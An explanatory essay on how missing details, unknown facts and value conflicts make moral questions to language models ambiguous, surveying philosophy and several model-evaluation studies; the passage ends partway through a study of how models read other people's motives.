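# Missing details, unknown facts and value conflict as sources of ambiguity in moral questions put to language models

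## Three reasons a moral question can be hard to answer

Many of the moral questions people ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no clear answer as asked. The asker may have left out a detail that matters, or the answer may depend on a fact nobody yet knows. People may also know all the relevant facts and still disagree, because two things worth caring about conflict. These cases look similar from the outside, since a careful judge hesitates over any of them and a group of judges tends to split. But they call for different replies, and a model that can't distinguish them will often give the wrong one.

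A parent might write, "I read my daughter's messages. Was that wrong?" This is hard to answer because it omits the daughter's age. Few people would object if she is seven, but most would if she is thirty.

In the version with the stranger, the parent adds that the daughter is 15 and that a man she has never met has been writing to her. The parent has shared everything they know, but the most important fact, whether the man is dangerous, is one that nobody can yet determine.

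In the agreed-facts version, everyone knows her age, who the man was, what the messages contained and how she felt when she found out. People still disagree because some give more weight to her privacy and others to her safety.

### What could resolve the question

A verdict is a judgment that an act is wrong, permissible or good, or that one option is better than another. Each version has a different obstacle to a verdict, and the quickest way to identify it is to ask what could remove it.

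A missing detail is a morally relevant fact that the scenario leaves out but the asker could supply. Language model researchers usually call this underspecification. An unknown fact is one that neither the asker nor the model knows, such as an outcome or another person's motive. Investigating or waiting could reveal it, but questioning the asker will not. A value conflict is a clash between moral considerations that remains even when people agree on all the relevant facts.

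When a detail is missing, the model should ask a clarifying question whose answer could change the verdict or the advice, such as "How old is she?" When a fact is unknown, it should give a conditional verdict ("if he meant her harm, you were right to look; if he did not, you were wrong"), or probabilities if somebody has them. When values conflict, it should explain the reasons for respecting her privacy, the reasons for protecting her safety, and why thoughtful people disagree.

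The test classifies a question as asked by a particular person, not a topic. The daughter's age is a missing detail when her parent asks, but it may be an unknown fact when the question comes from a neighbour who barely knows the family. A question can also be hard for more than one reason. Even if the stranger is known to have been dangerous, some people will still object to a parent secretly reading a 15-year-old's messages.

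Even when no further fact would settle a moral question, some answers may be better than others, since argument and reflection can still move people. *To offer or request?*, a paper on prenatal testing, discusses genetic tests in pregnancy that sometimes find variants whose effect on health is not yet known. Clinics must decide whether to offer this information routinely or only to women who request it. The variant's effect is an unknown fact. But even if everyone agreed on how each policy would affect women's reproductive autonomy, they would still have to weigh that against equal access to care, access to information and solidarity, and they could not work out how from the agreed facts alone. The paper nonetheless allows that such a dilemma may well have a solution, and that people may be stuck mainly because the situation is new.

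### Where the distinction comes from

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson drew the distinction between the stranger version and the agreed-facts version in an essay written in 1941 and included in *Facts and Values* (1963). Two people disagree in belief when they believe things that cannot both be true. They disagree in attitude when one favours something the other opposes, so they cannot both have their way. His main example is a union and a company arguing over whether the workers ought to get more pay. The two sides may disagree about the cost of living or what the company can afford, but they also want different things, and Stevenson thought this second disagreement was dominant. The argument ends if the company comes to favour the higher wage, even if the cost of living is still in dispute, but continues if the two sides come to share every belief they have raised and still want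 different things.

Attitudes often depend on beliefs, so facts can and do end moral disputes. Stevenson argued that they are not guaranteed to. Two people could share all their beliefs, make no error, omit no evidence, and still disagree in attitude because of temperament, upbringing or social position. He declined to say how often this happens.

The wage example also shows what makes a fact relevant. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will rightly call this irrelevant, even though it is true, because it is unlikely to change anybody's attitude. Much the same applies to clarifying questions, which must be about details that could change the moral judgment, such as the daughter's age rather than the make of her phone.

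One person can face these difficulties without disagreeing with anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* entry, Stevenson located moral problems in uncertainty within one person as well as in disagreement between people. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) focuses almost entirely on uncertainty within one person. In one of its examples, Alice has £20, which would buy her a pleasant meal out or four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows everything relevant about what the money would do, but she is morally uncertain about whether she must give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

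In one example, a doctor named Susan has a patient with one of two equally likely conditions. One drug cures the first condition but kills a patient with the second, another does the reverse, and a third almost cures either. Susan's uncertainty is empirical because she lacks a diagnosis, yet it is fairly clear what she should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a nearly identical case and concludes that there is an important sense in which the doctor ought to prescribe the safe drug, even though it is the only option certain not to be the best. So a person can lack the facts needed to tell which act would turn out best and still be able to judge what to do now.

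Ordinary people also seem to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty* (Theisen, 2024) reports psychological studies that found two dimensions in people's uncertainty about moral cases. These dimensions closely match the philosophers' division between empirical and normative uncertainty. Theisen uses "moral uncertainty" for both kinds, while MacAskill and colleagues use it only for the kind Alice has.

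These philosophers have no separate category for the missing age and treat it as one more unknown fact. It becomes a category of its own only in conversation, where the person asking knows the fact and the one judging does not. The LessWrong post *Three kinds of moral uncertainty* does distinguish three kinds, partly by what would resolve each, but the kind it adds is uncertainty about how to describe one's own values. A reader's comment beneath the post points out that a person may feel torn between two values when more information would settle the matter, so feeling torn is poor evidence of a value conflict.

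### What a value conflict is not

Philosophers disagree about whether a moral conflict can lack a right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* separates epistemic conflicts, in which one requirement takes priority but the agent cannot tell which, from ontological conflicts, in which neither takes priority. Only an ontological conflict would be a genuine dilemma, and some philosophers deny that any exist.

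The entry's best-known case is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who in occupied France must choose between joining the fight against the Germans and staying with his mother, who has no other consolation. Some attribute his difficulty to uncertain consequences, since he ought to go if he could be sure of making a difference to the war and stay if he would make none. Others hold that the two duties are equally weighty and that the consequences are irrelevant. The same case therefore involves an unknown fact on the first reading and a value conflict on the second. According to the entry, not knowing which obligation prevails does not show that neither does. Value conflict in the agreed-facts sense means only that people who share the facts still disagree, whether or not one of them is right.

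Doubt about which moral theory is true differs from a value conflict. A person may be unsure whether to accept utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, or a theory built on individual rights. The parent may never have heard of either theory and be certain that privacy and safety both matter, yet still find that the two conflict over the phone. Someone unsure which theory is true may also face no conflict in a given case, because both theories forbid the act. The distinction is not sharp, however. Alice is unsure how much weight to give strangers, which sounds much like a value conflict, and MacAskill and colleagues say that the "theories" in their framework can stand for single considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. More facts about the daughter or the stranger would not help with either kind of problem.

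Vagueness can easily be mistaken for value conflict, as when a parent asks whether what happened was a betrayal, as the daughter calls it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* contrasts vague words with ambiguous ones. "Child" is ambiguous between offspring of any age and young offspring. A speaker can clear that up by saying which was meant, but can't make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. Some borderline cases are borderline only relative to a method. For example, a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. Other borderline cases resemble value conflicts because no possible inquiry could settle them.

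When a word is vague, people may agree completely on how much privacy and safety matter and how bad the act was, and be unsure only whether to call it "betrayal". They can check this by retelling the story without that word. If nothing is left to argue about, the difficulty came from the word.

The check has limits, because moral concepts are vague. In *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, Gamester points to borderline cases of permissibility. In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty imagines a zygote developing into a child in an artificial incubator and asks whether there is a specific millisecond at which it acquires a moral status above a cat's. A daughter's claim to privacy presumably grows just as gradually between seven and seventeen, without starting on any particular birthday.

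### Measuring division and confidence

If ten people answer the parent's question and five say "wrong" and five say "permissible", their verdict distribution is one half for each answer. A language model's verdict distribution is the probability it assigns to each possible verdict.

Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. It is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits, where $p_i$ is the share of verdict $i$. An even split between two verdicts has an entropy of one bit, a nine-to-one split has about 0.47 bits, and unanimity has zero.

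Entropy measures how divided the judges are, but not why. Each version of the parent's question could produce an entropy of exactly one bit for a different reason. In the missing-age version, half the judges may picture a small girl and half a young woman. In the stranger version, half may guess that the man is dangerous. In the agreed-facts version, half may put privacy first. Researchers can split a model's entropy by source only if they have more than one distribution.

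A count of verdicts also leaves out respondents who cannot choose, unless the researcher includes indecision as an answer. One person's indecision is different from disagreement between people, and it is informative. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares how people and language models allocate kidneys. It treats indecision as a possible sign of unresolved moral conflict and finds that the models expressed indecision far less often than people did.

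Calibration is how closely expressed confidence matches how often answers prove correct, or how many people agree with them. Humans are not good at it. MacAskill and colleagues cite research in which people who claimed to be 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. In the stranger version, if a model is well calibrated and puts the chance of danger at 70% in a hundred cases, about seventy of the strangers should turn out to be dangerous.

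In the version where the facts are agreed, no later event can show whether the answer was right. MacAskill and colleagues argue more generally that because fundamental moral truths are necessarily true, nobody can directly count how often confident moral views turn out right. As an indirect sign, they suggest that a person who is 99% sure of a moral theory and abandons it a year later was probably overconfident. Models can be tested in a more workable way, by comparing their estimates of public opinion with surveys. If a model estimates that 70% of people would call the act wrong, researchers can ask people and check. This tests how well the model predicts opinion, which doesn't establish whether its moral judgments are right.

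### Why the same "it depends" will not do

A hedge is wording that weakens or withholds a verdict, such as "perhaps" or "it depends". Hedges are easy to miscount. "Your reaction seems reasonable" is a hedge, but "your reaction is reasonable" asserts a moral judgment. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) excludes "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" from its list of hedges because a reading of 200 uses of these words, from a corpus of about 164,000 explanations, found no true hedges.

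A bare "it depends" is an inadequate reply to the parent in all three versions. In the missing-age version it is true but nearly useless, because the parent knows the daughter's age and could have had a verdict after one question, but can't tell from the reply that her age matters. In the stranger version it prompts the parent to look for a detail to add when there is none to give. A more helpful reply would give the verdict for each possibility and explain how someone might find out about the man. "It depends" is closest to a fair answer in the agreed-facts version, but it still suggests that a fact is missing, and the parent could keep adding details without getting any nearer to a verdict. The reply should say that the answer depends on how much weight the daughter's privacy should have against her safety.

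Some evidence suggests that a model's hedging is a poor guide to whether a question is missing details, though this evidence comes from factual questions. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), some questions lacked a referent, the particular person or thing the question was about. When models answered these anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time. They hedged 27.3% of those wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Models stated an assumption or noted the missing context before answering in only 27 of their 471 attempted answers to the incomplete questions. If models treat moral questions the same way, a parent who asks one cannot tell from the presence or absence of a hedge whether the question left anything out.

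## Missing details and how they change a moral verdict

Many people would answer the parent's question about the messages without knowing the daughter's age. They would picture a girl of perhaps thirteen and decide whether a parent may read her messages. If the parent then mentioned that she was thirty, they would change their answer, and this would not be inconsistent. Such a judgment is defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable given what the judge knows, but further information can overturn it.

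### Default verdicts and what overturns them

Much everyday inference can be overturned by a new detail. Someone who hears that a drinking glass fell will suppose that it broke, and will take this back on learning that it landed on a pile of laundry. *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) turned this pattern into a task for language models. Each example has a premise, a hypothesis about it, and an update consistent with the premise. The update is a weakener if it would make a person think the hypothesis less likely to be true, and a strengthener if it would make them think it more likely. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), which uses the same data, gives the example of people sitting around a rectangular table who seem to be having a work meeting. Learning that they are toddlers makes this less likely.

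For moral judgments, Rudinger and colleagues dropped the premise and used a social norm as the hypothesis. They took about 10,000 norms from a much larger crowd-written collection and asked five people to extend each one twice, once with "especially if" and once with "unless". For example, the norm that you should help your family with funeral expenses is strengthened if they have asked you to chip in and weakened if you can't afford it. The norm that it is good to respect your parents is weakened if they are abusive. The people extending the norms were not allowed to simply negate them, but could say that nothing would strengthen or weaken a norm. They wrote roughly 49,000 strengtheners and 46,000 weakeners. Other people then rated these additions without knowing which kind each was meant to be, and recognised 90% of the strengtheners and 85% of the weakeners.

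A defeasible moral judgment begins with a default verdict on a bare description. An added detail then strengthens, weakens or reverses that verdict. A weakener need not reverse it. For example, reading a 16-year-old's messages is harder to defend than reading a 12-year-old's, but someone who thinks parents may check on their children might still call both permissible.

A detail can also overturn a verdict in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits the philosopher John Pollock with separating rebutting defeaters, which give a reason for the opposite conclusion, from undercutting defeaters, which remove the support for the original one. Suppose the default verdict is that the parent did wrong. If the daughter had been missing since morning, her absence rebuts the verdict because it gave the parent a strong reason to intrude on her privacy.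 If she had handed over her phone and asked the parent to find a message from her school, her request undercuts the verdict because the parent did not intrude. The advice would differ in the two cases, since only the first parent might still owe her an explanation.

Rudinger and colleagues also found that recognising a weakener is much easier than thinking of one. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, told strengtheners of social norms from weakeners 86.2% of the time, almost as often as people did (87.6%). Some of its accuracy came from giveaways in the wording, since a version that saw only the added sentence, without the norm, still scored 71.6%. When asked to write additions, GPT-2 XL, an early ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, produced ones that worked as intended 68% of the time, against 87% for people. For about a third of the norms, GPT-2 models offered the same sentence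 as both a strengthener and a weakener. These models are tiny by present standards, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But writing an addition resembles asking a clarifying question more than recognising one does, because the model must think of a detail nobody has supplied.

### How far added context moves a verdict

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how added context affects models' moral judgments. Their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not deceive". In one, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. Most dilemmas also come in up to three altered versions. One adds consequences, such as that the killing could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Another adds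 emotional detail, in this case terrified screams on a recording. The third changes the relationship, so that the hostages are "your family".

Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, across three phrasings of the question and both orders of the options. On the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 usually followed the rule. When context was added, nearly all the models chose to break it more often, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points, and models that were strict at first shifted about as much as the others. Spelling out the consequences had the largest average effect, and changing the relationship had the smallest.

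People showed the opposite order. Among 132 mostly young Europeans who judged 20 of the scenarios, closeness of relationship changed the share choosing to break the rule by 12.2 percentage points, emotion by 10.5 and consequences by 8.3. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was also a poor predictor of whether its answers would shift when theirs did. GPT-4o Mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals and OpenHermes, a small open model, on only 35%, but OpenHermes's answers matched people's shifts more closely when the added context concerned consequences or emotion.

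These numbers show that context affects models' choices, but they only loosely measure the effect of missing details. If a model's chance of killing the leader rises from 10% to 20%, its verdict is still that he should live. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 did change sides in many of the emotional or consequence versions, even though they were decisive on the original dilemmas. But much of the added text gives little new information. The original already says that killing the leader is the only way to save the hostages, and anyone could guess that they are frightened. Only the change of relationship clearly replaces one fact with another, and models on average responded least to that change.

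The format also doesn't let a model ask who the hostages are. A reply that chose neither action counted as a refusal or an invalid answer, whereas the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly at least allows the verdict "not enough info". Sauter and Schirmer list the lack of clarification requests as one limitation of their design.

In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) began with human verdicts instead. They chose six acts (euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to comfort someone, lying for one's own benefit, stealing and illegal protest) and wrote 50 variants of each. They asked 101 people, most of them Spanish or French, whether variants deserved blame, support or neither, and about 17 people judged each one. The researchers' system, COMETH, then grouped variants of the same act into "contexts" with similar verdict distributions.

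It does this one variant at a time, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of people giving verdict $i$ on the new variant, and $q_i$ is the average share in an existing context. The variant joins the closest context if the divergence is below 0.12. Otherwise it starts a new context. Contexts that become similar merge. In one variant, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. About 18% of people blamed him, 24% were neutral and 59% supported him. COMETH assigned the case to a context that averages 8%, 33% and 59%, which gives a divergence of about 0.06.

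COMETH predicts verdicts from a scenario's text by having a language model list short features that the variants in a context share, then learning how much weight to give each one. For euthanasia, explicit consent indicated a context in which people supported the act. Its predictions matched the most common human verdict about 60% of the time. When asked directly, the same three open models matched it about 30% of the time, which is no better than guessing among three verdicts. None of them was a frontier model, so the comparison is stronger evidence for COMETH than against language models in general.

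The human data are more useful here because they show that people blame or support nominally the same act depending on its circumstances. They don't show which circumstance changed people's judgment, since variants differ in several ways at once, and two variants can end up in the same context for unrelated reasons. The farmer's case also shows how easily a missing detail gets filled in. Its feature list includes "Armed attacker", although the sentence about the stranger mentions no weapon. Unless the phrase refers to the farmer, the language model seems to have added a detail that many people would want to ask about.

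### Noticing what a story leaves out

In both of these datasets, the researchers chose the details. A model giving advice has to notice for itself when one is missing. Few studies had tested this when Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) examined it in *Discerning What Matters*. The main exception they found was ClarifyDelphi, a system trained to ask clarifying questions.

Their first experiment used twelve vignettes from earlier research, including the case of Heinz, whose dying wife needs a drug he can't afford. Six language models and a group of lay people answered the same questions about each vignette: which features matter morally, how much each one matters, why, what the person should do, and what other information might be relevant. The researchers compared the models with the best of the four to six human answers to each vignette, which is a higher standard than the average person's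 answer.

Another 590 people saw pairs of answers and said which was better on each of the five skills. The researchers used 2,016 such comparisons to calculate a score for every model on every skill, with the lay answers set at zero. The scores are log-odds, so a model with score $\beta$ beats the lay answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$. No model did significantly worse than lay people on any skill. Four of the six models did better at spotting further relevant information. DeepSeek V3 scored highest on this skill at 0.22, a small lead over the lay answers that amounts to winning about 55% of the time.

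Kilov and colleagues doubted that this result would carry over to real situations. The published vignettes might have been in the models' training data. They were also what Kilov and colleagues call pre-highlighted, meaning that the writer had already picked out what matters. Vignette writers keep details of obvious moral importance and cut incidental ones, such as the weather or the furniture. They use verbs like "steal" or "save" that make the stakes clear, and they usually end with a choice between two options. Readers also expect a storyteller to mention only what is relevant, so they assume the details included are important.

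A pre-highlighted version of the parent's question might read: "A mother secretly reads her teenage daughter's private messages. Should she have respected her privacy?" A real parent might instead describe a phone buzzing on the kitchen counter after a late shift, and mention in passing that the daughter was home from university. The reader would have to infer her approximate age from that detail. The expectation of relevance probably also discourages questions, since readers have no reason to look for a gap if they trust the author to have included everything important.

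The second experiment therefore used twelve new vignettes, adapted from an unpublished collection of everyday stories. The researchers removed morally loaded language and hid the relevant details among irrelevant ones. In one story, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. It has rained, a train passes, dogs bark, and the family's three young children are thin and wear threadbare clothes. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable, and his boss tells him to keep quiet about what he saw. The question is what else he should do. Professional philosophers also answered this time, and 586 new raters made 2,688 comparisons. The table lists every model that differed significantly from lay people.

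| Skill | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying morally relevant features | Better: GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 |
| Weighing their importance | Better: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Giving reasons why they matter | Better: GPT-4o | None |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | Better: Llama 3.3 | None |
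| Spotting further relevant information | Better: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Better: Gemini 1.5 Flash |

The reversal is in identifying and weighing what the story contains. At spotting what further information would help, the models other than Gemini lost their lead over lay people but did not fall behind them. Gemini was better than lay people at this but worse at picking out what mattered in the story itself. A model like that might well ask the parent for relevant information that the parent had already given. The philosophers did no better than lay people on any of the five skills.

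There are several reasons to treat this result cautiously. Different lay people answered the new vignettes, so the models' lead may have shrunk partly because the human answers were better. Raters may also have been responding to style, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody checked whether the information a model asked for would have changed its verdict. Much stronger models have since replaced all six that were tested. More importantly for missing details, the models were explicitly asked what other information might be relevant, and a model that answers that question well can still give the parent a verdict without asking for any missing information.

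One of the same researchers takes a more optimistic view. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark of moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, philosophers had written a rubric of 10 to 30 points for scoring an analysis. Leading models had covered only about 60 to 75% of these points in free-form analyses. Zhu and Lazar thought the comparison unfair because the philosophers had been listing considerations while the models had been writing answers, and a good answer doesn't mention everything. So they gave the models the same task as the philosophers.

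On a sample of 100 cases, rubrics written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6%, 88.0% and 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics. The same models' free-form answers had scored between 68% and 72%. The models also raised many points that the philosophers had left out, some of which bear directly on missing details. Of the criteria that only the models included, 371 were about distinguishing fact from assumption, compared with 55 of those that only the philosophers included.

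This is good evidence that models know what kinds of things matter, which they need to know to notice when one is missing. For example, a model won't notice that a child's age is missing unless it knows that age affects her claim to privacy. But a rubric for a written dilemma mostly lists considerations that the dilemma already raises, and MoReBench's dilemmas are carefully curated, so they probably have much of the pre-highlighting that worried Kilov and colleagues. To notice a gap, a model must also compare what matters with what the asker has said, without being asked to list what matters. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write good rubrics and still fail in messier settings where it has to work out for itself what matters.

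Rubrics from four much smaller models captured 81 to 86% of the philosophers' content, nearly as much as the frontier models' did, but the smaller models' free-form answers scored only 54 to 58%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have most of the relevant moral knowledge. However, fairly generic lists of considerations may also match most of the philosophers' points, in which case a high score is weaker evidence about any particular case.

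### Can a scenario ever be complete?

All of this assumes that only some descriptions leave out something important, and moral particularists give a reason to doubt that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains that, on their view, whether an act is right depends on its particular combination of features in context, not on general principles. Their best-known argument starts from holism about reasons, the view that a consideration that counts for an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its humour is normally a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive, and may be an especially good reason if the mood is too sombre.

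In the parent's case, the daughter is twelve, which is normally a reason to allow some supervision, but perhaps not if the parent uses what they read to humiliate her. That might change again if she had asked to be supervised. If a further fact could always change the significance of the facts already given, no finite description would settle the verdict. Every moral question would have a missing detail, and a model could keep asking for more forever.

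The trouble with this argument is that, under holism, any reason could work differently in some other case but may still work normally in this one. Particularists and their sympathisers also have ways to reach a verdict without searching for more details. Jonathan Dancy, the most prominent particularist, allows that a feature can have a default status. If pain is not bad in some case, something must explain why, but if it is bad, no further explanation is needed. Richard Holton suggests that "lying is wrong" means that if an act is a lie "and that's it", then it is wrong. Mark Lance and Margaret Little treat such statements as true under normal conditions, which exclude, for example, a game built on bluffing.

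Some defenders of principles go further, arguing that moral skill would be impossible unless a finite number of considerations mattered, and mattered in regular ways. Others reply that people gain knowledge in many areas without such principles. A model can advise the parent without settling this dispute, but it needs a rule for when to stop asking questions. One workable rule is to count a detail as missing only if different plausible values would lead to different verdicts.

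To apply the rule, the model judges the case under each value that an unstated fact could plausibly have, given what the asker has said. The daughter's age clearly counts as a missing detail, but whether her phone was locked probably doesn't. Guessing her passcode would make the intrusion somewhat worse, but for most people it wouldn't turn a permissible act into a wrong one, so it is a weakener. A kidnapper's order to read the messages would change the verdict, but nothing in the question suggests there was one.

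The rule is stricter than the definition of a weakener, and it excludes the particularist's endless possibilities unless there is some reason to take them seriously. It sets no threshold for how plausible a value must be, which should depend on the stakes. Ethan should find out whether the children are getting enough to eat even if poverty and hand-me-downs are the more likely explanation, because missing neglect would be so harmful. The rule also can't help with a detail the model never thinks of, so the ability to think of weakeners matters a great deal.

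It also gives different results for judges with different values. Someone who believes that parents may never read their children's messages doesn't need to ask the daughter's age. In the hostage case, whether the captives are the asker's own family is a missing detail only for a judge who thinks family ties can justify a killing that would otherwise be wrong.

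## Unknown facts about outcomes and motives

In the stranger version of the parent's question, a man the daughter has never met has been writing to her. A model could reasonably ask whether he has suggested meeting, since the parent might know. But once the parent has told the model everything they know, further questions will only produce guesses about whether he is dangerous.

Evidence from elsewhere might settle it. The daughter may know more than she has said, and her school or the police may recognise the man's name. Waiting might settle it too, but the harm the parent fears could happen in the meantime. If neither will help in time, the parent has to act on a probability. The case is awkward because reading the messages would provide evidence, but it is also the act the parent is trying to justify.

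### Acting on a probability

Suppose the parent has not yet picked up the phone. Let $p$ be the probability that reading the messages would avert a serious harm, $H$ the badness of that harm, and $B$ the badness of the breach of privacy on the same scale. Not reading leaves an expected harm of $pH$. Reading removes that expected harm but costs $B$ for certain. So reading is the better option when $pH > B$, or

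$$p > \frac{B}{H}$$

If $H$ is 10, a parent who puts the breach at 1 should read the messages if $p$ is above 0.1, and a parent who puts it at 5 should read them only if $p$ is above 0.5. If both think that $p$ is 0.3, reading averts an expected harm of 3, so the first parent should read the messages and the second should not, even though they agree on every fact.

The facts determine $p$, and each parent's values determine the threshold for reading the messages, so new evidence can end the argument without changing anyone's values. The parents disagree only while $p$ is between their thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5. Both would read the messages if the man turned out to have a conviction for grooming and $p$ rose to 0.8, and neither would if he turned out to be a friend's cousin and $p$ fell to 0.02.

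The formula makes facts and values look more separate than they are. $B$ depends partly on facts, such as whether the daughter would find out, and $p$ has to include the chance that reading would help, since a dangerous man may write nothing suspicious. Still, a model with data on how often such contacts turn out badly can help the parent estimate $p$, whereas statistics can't determine how much the daughter's privacy matters. More evidence about $p$ is worth seeking only if it could change what the parent does, which is roughly what decision theorists mean by the value of information.

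The calculation is also consequentialist, in that it judges acts by their results. As Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues explain in *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, the most influential forms of consequentialism require choosing the act with the highest expected value. Someone who believes that the daughter has a right to privacy will object that a favorable calculation does not by itself justify accepting $B$. With the first parent's numbers, a 12% chance of averting harm is enough to justify reading everything she has written, which seems far too low a threshold if privacy is a right.

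On an absolute version of this view, no value of $p$ would be enough. A more moderate version, threshold deontology, holds that rights prevail unless enough good is at stake. This threshold is an amount of good, not a probability. Neither version has a settled account of risk. Nelkin and colleagues point out that it is unclear what a threshold deontologist should say about a small chance of a very great harm, which the stranger may pose.

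Ordinary people don't simply follow expected value either. In one of the experiments that Nelkin and colleagues describe, participants generally favoured sacrificing four people to save five for certain, but opposed sacrificing four for a 1% chance of saving 500, although the expected number saved is the same. Reading the messages is similar in that it does a definite wrong for an uncertain rescue, so many people may want $p$ to be well above $B/H$ before they approve. The comparison is loose, though, because in the experiment some people die to save others, while the daughter would bear both the breach and the benefit of protection.

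### When readers do not believe the story

Researchers often try to remove unknown facts by stipulating them. In the footbridge version of the trolley problem, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Readers are told that this will work, so any disagreement ought to be about values, but many readers don't fully believe it.

Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, gave 401 people one of two dilemmas. In one, a truck driver must either swerve into a bystander or knock a car carrying five people off a cliff. In the other, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the participant pushes an innocent man off a cliff. Although each dilemma stated who would die and who would survive, participants on average put the probability of the stated deaths at about 77% and of the stated survivals at only about 54%.

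Participants were especially sceptical about the gangster. On average, they put the probability of the stated survivals at roughly 40% in the hostage dilemma and 68% in the car dilemma. When there were only two options, between 70% and 77% preferred killing the one person in the car dilemma, compared with 39% to 43% in the hostage dilemma. This difference was no longer significant once Shou and Song took the probability estimates into account. The estimates were much the same when people gave them before choosing, and when a third option saved everyone, so that nobody had a killing to justify. This suggests that participants did not invent the estimates to justify their choices.

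Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018), in *Certain Outcomes, Uncertain Intuitions*, report that across seven studies with 968 people, participants replaced the stipulated outcomes with their own estimates, which influenced their moral judgments. An apparent moral difference between two scenarios may therefore partly be a difference in how likely their outcomes seem, according to *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (2018).

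In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* (Shou, Olney and colleagues, 2020), 84 people judged 18 familiar dilemmas. The table compares the footbridge case with the switch case, in which diverting the trolley kills one person on a side track. The expected numbers of survivors are calculated from the average estimates, so pushing the man gives 5 × 0.685 + (1 − 0.864), or about 3.6.

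| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the five survive if you kill the one | 83.6% | 68.5% |
| Chance that the one dies if you kill him | 80.3% | 86.4% |
| Chance that the one survives if you do nothing | 78.2% | 86.8% |
| Chance that the five die if you do nothing | 77.1% | 74.5% |
| Expected survivors if you kill the one | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Expected survivors if you do nothing | 1.9 | 2.1 |
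| Share who thought killing the one morally better | 55% | 24% |

Participants thought that pushing the man was less likely to work than diverting the trolley, which probably explains part of the difference in approval but can't explain all of it. By their own average estimates, pushing him would still leave more people alive than doing nothing, yet only 24% thought it morally better. Some of the rest presumably objected to the pushing itself.

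Small changes in wording can also change people's judgments. Shou and colleagues gave dilemmas to another 272 people and found that describing outcomes as having a "100% chance" instead of saying that they "will" happen raised approval of pushing the man from 35.5% to 43.3%. Some readers reject the story altogether. Nautilus' *It's Time to Retire the Trolley Problem* cites two 2009 studies in which about 5% and 12% of participants said they had been unable to take the description seriously.

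So readers may disagree on the facts even when a vignette presents the outcome as certain. In Sauter and Schirmer's hostage dilemma, someone who refuses to kill the gang's leader may think the killing wrong, or may doubt that it would save anyone. Researchers can find out fairly easily by asking each judge for a verdict and for the probability of the stated outcome. The participants in these experiments were people, and a language model might not discount a stipulated outcome in the same way, but its refusal is just as hard to interpret without that probability.

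### Other people's motives

Many everyday moral questions depend on what somebody else was thinking, which the person asking usually doesn't know. For example, whether a friend who hasn't repaid a loan has behaved badly depends on whether they forgot or are avoiding repayment.

Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, tested how models handle such cases. They wrote 24 short prompts based on situations the first author had encountered, six each on early romance, teachers and students, workplaces, and friendships. In one, a supervisor has been unusually cold in two meetings, though nothing explicit has happened, and the employee asks whether they are overthinking it. Half the prompts were in the first person and half in the third. They included a situation only if it had several plausible readings, nobody could check the other person's intention at the time, and the readings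 would call for different responses or imply a different relationship.

GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each answered every prompt once in March 2025, giving 72 responses, which the first author coded. In 63 of them, the model gave advice that assumed one reading of the situation. Gemini did this in all 24 of its responses, GPT in 23 and Claude in 16.

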